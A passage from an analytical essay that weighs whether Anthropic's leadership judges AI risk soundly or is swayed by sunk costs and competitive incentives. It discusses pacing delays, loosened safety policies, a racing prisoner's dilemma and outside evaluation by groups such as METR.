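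The size of the sacrifice is less clear. Six weeks of the payments due in the coming year come to about $8 billion, but the company could use the computers it is paying for to serve customers or do other research. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise gives no sign that investors objected. A delay that costs little is weak evidence of what the founders would do if caution threatened the company's ability to pay its suppliers.

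Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop more capable ones. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon, which should stop rather than just slow down. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result is not an independent check on Lifland's.

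Companies have also weakened earlier promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models, but in February 2026 it adopted a policy that no longer required it to pause unilaterally. OpenAI decided in April 2025 that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones, provided it announced the change.

These companies loosened their promises as their spending rose, as they would if growing investment made them less cautious. But both changes made one company's caution depend on what its competitors do. A company that judged the danger accurately but expected to lose customers to reckless rivals would make the same changes, and so would one that sincerely thought stopping alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic's later delay was a move toward caution, made when its spending commitments were enormous.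 This counts against a simple theory in which more investment always means less caution, though by then the employees' statement and other companies' support had made caution easier.

### Whether commitment is bending judgement

Few commentators apply research on dissonance or sunk costs to AI companies. The closest argument is in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Amodei asserts more than he argues that good management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. His point is about what the strategy logically requires, and he does not mention sunk costs. He also agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse.

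A fuller version of the argument is that the founders have staked their careers, reputations and sense of being good people on the belief that they can build powerful AI safely. If the belief is false, they have spent years speeding up something terrible. They can admit almost any amount of danger as long as they keep that belief, and the evidence is ambiguous enough for them to keep it. This would explain how a person can describe a possible catastrophe in detail and then go back to building the technology that could cause it.

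Knowing about the pressure would not necessarily protect them. Quartz noted that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". The venture capitalist whom Guenzel quotes could also describe how past investments affected her firm, but that did not prevent the effect.

Lifland, an outside forecaster, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, whereas he reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. This disagreement may not be evidence of bias, because people who founded an AI company and people who forecast AI's dangers probably disagreed from the start. The forecasters have commitments too. In the valve experiment, even participants who had only given an anonymous forecast misread later evidence in its favour, and Lifland's group publishes its forecasts under its own name.

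The evidence for distorted judgement is therefore weak. It would be much stronger if the founders were more optimistic than colleagues who joined with the same views, saw the same internal results and had as much money at stake. The employees' statement can't show whether they are, because founders and later recruits signed the same text.

### Incentives without bias

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, offers a simpler explanation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money" unless governments change the incentives. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but thinks it makes little difference. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to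 the public. The sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, more than any before it.

Competition could produce this result even among people who see the danger clearly. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported growing agreement that progress may soon have to slow, although any company that slowed down alone would lose too much. For example, two companies might each earn 6 if both slowed down, but 3 if both raced, because racing might lead to a disaster that ruins them. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. Each company earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn 3.

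A rule that bound both companies would double what each earns, so both should want one. This fits the companies' behaviour rather well, since their leaders ask governments for limits on everyone but take only small steps on their own. Executives in denial would be expected to oppose such limits as unnecessary. But a company that is ahead might want limits just to keep its rivals behind, and Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning.

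The contracts strengthen this explanation. A company that needs $69.8 billion in a year from customers who can leave has an obvious reason to keep improving its models. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims in the filing that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A new chief executive with no past decisions to defend would inherit the same contracts and competitors.

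Incentives can also explain some of the caution. Amodei reports that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals become interested in a practice once they lose recruits over it. If so, some safety measures attract enough recruits to justify their cost. But almost any conduct fits this explanation, because caution can help recruitment and recklessness can help sales. The explanation is easier to test on unpublicised precautions that cost money and attract nobody, since it predicts that companies will avoid them.

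### Whether the companies are judging the risk soundly

Amodei himself makes most of the case for sound judgement. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold them back when something looks wrong. He also argues that carefully built AI can help defend against AI that others build carelessly. He considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states would continue and the world would lose large benefits in medicine and science.

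Amodei has also changed his mind in a way that does not suit his company. He maintains that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By September 2026 he thought a slowdown was necessary. He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what groups of agents might do. People who protect a belief usually explain such evidence away. His stake in the company had also grown enormously in those three years, which should have made the new view harder to accept.

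Some outsiders think Amodei is sincere. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha considers the suspicion that he is protecting his market position, replies "I don't buy it", and describes him as someone who feels obliged to say what is coming. But a person can be sincere and still wrong, as Gioia was about the Pinto. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't prove much either, because each new model is more capable than the ones people have already used safely.

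He could also be judging the danger correctly but be too hopeful about the remedy. His proposals look modest next to his own estimate of what would help. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock calculated that even if companies waited 60 days, the low end of what he recommends for legislation, before using new models for research, superintelligence would arrive only about four months later. He describes the 14-day version as a small first step and wants other limits, including government power to block dangerous training.

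Amodei writes that if Anthropic's leaders stopped believing that they could build AI safely, "we would stop". But their investment might keep them from giving up that belief, so a check by people without that investment would be more reassuring. The company has begun to provide one by giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. One evaluator, the nonprofit METR, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, then reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Letting outsiders look for bad news is more than 3M or the cigarette companies did. But as Karpf points out, the bank supervisors whom Amodei takes as his model are backed by a government that can impose serious penalties, and the evaluators are not.
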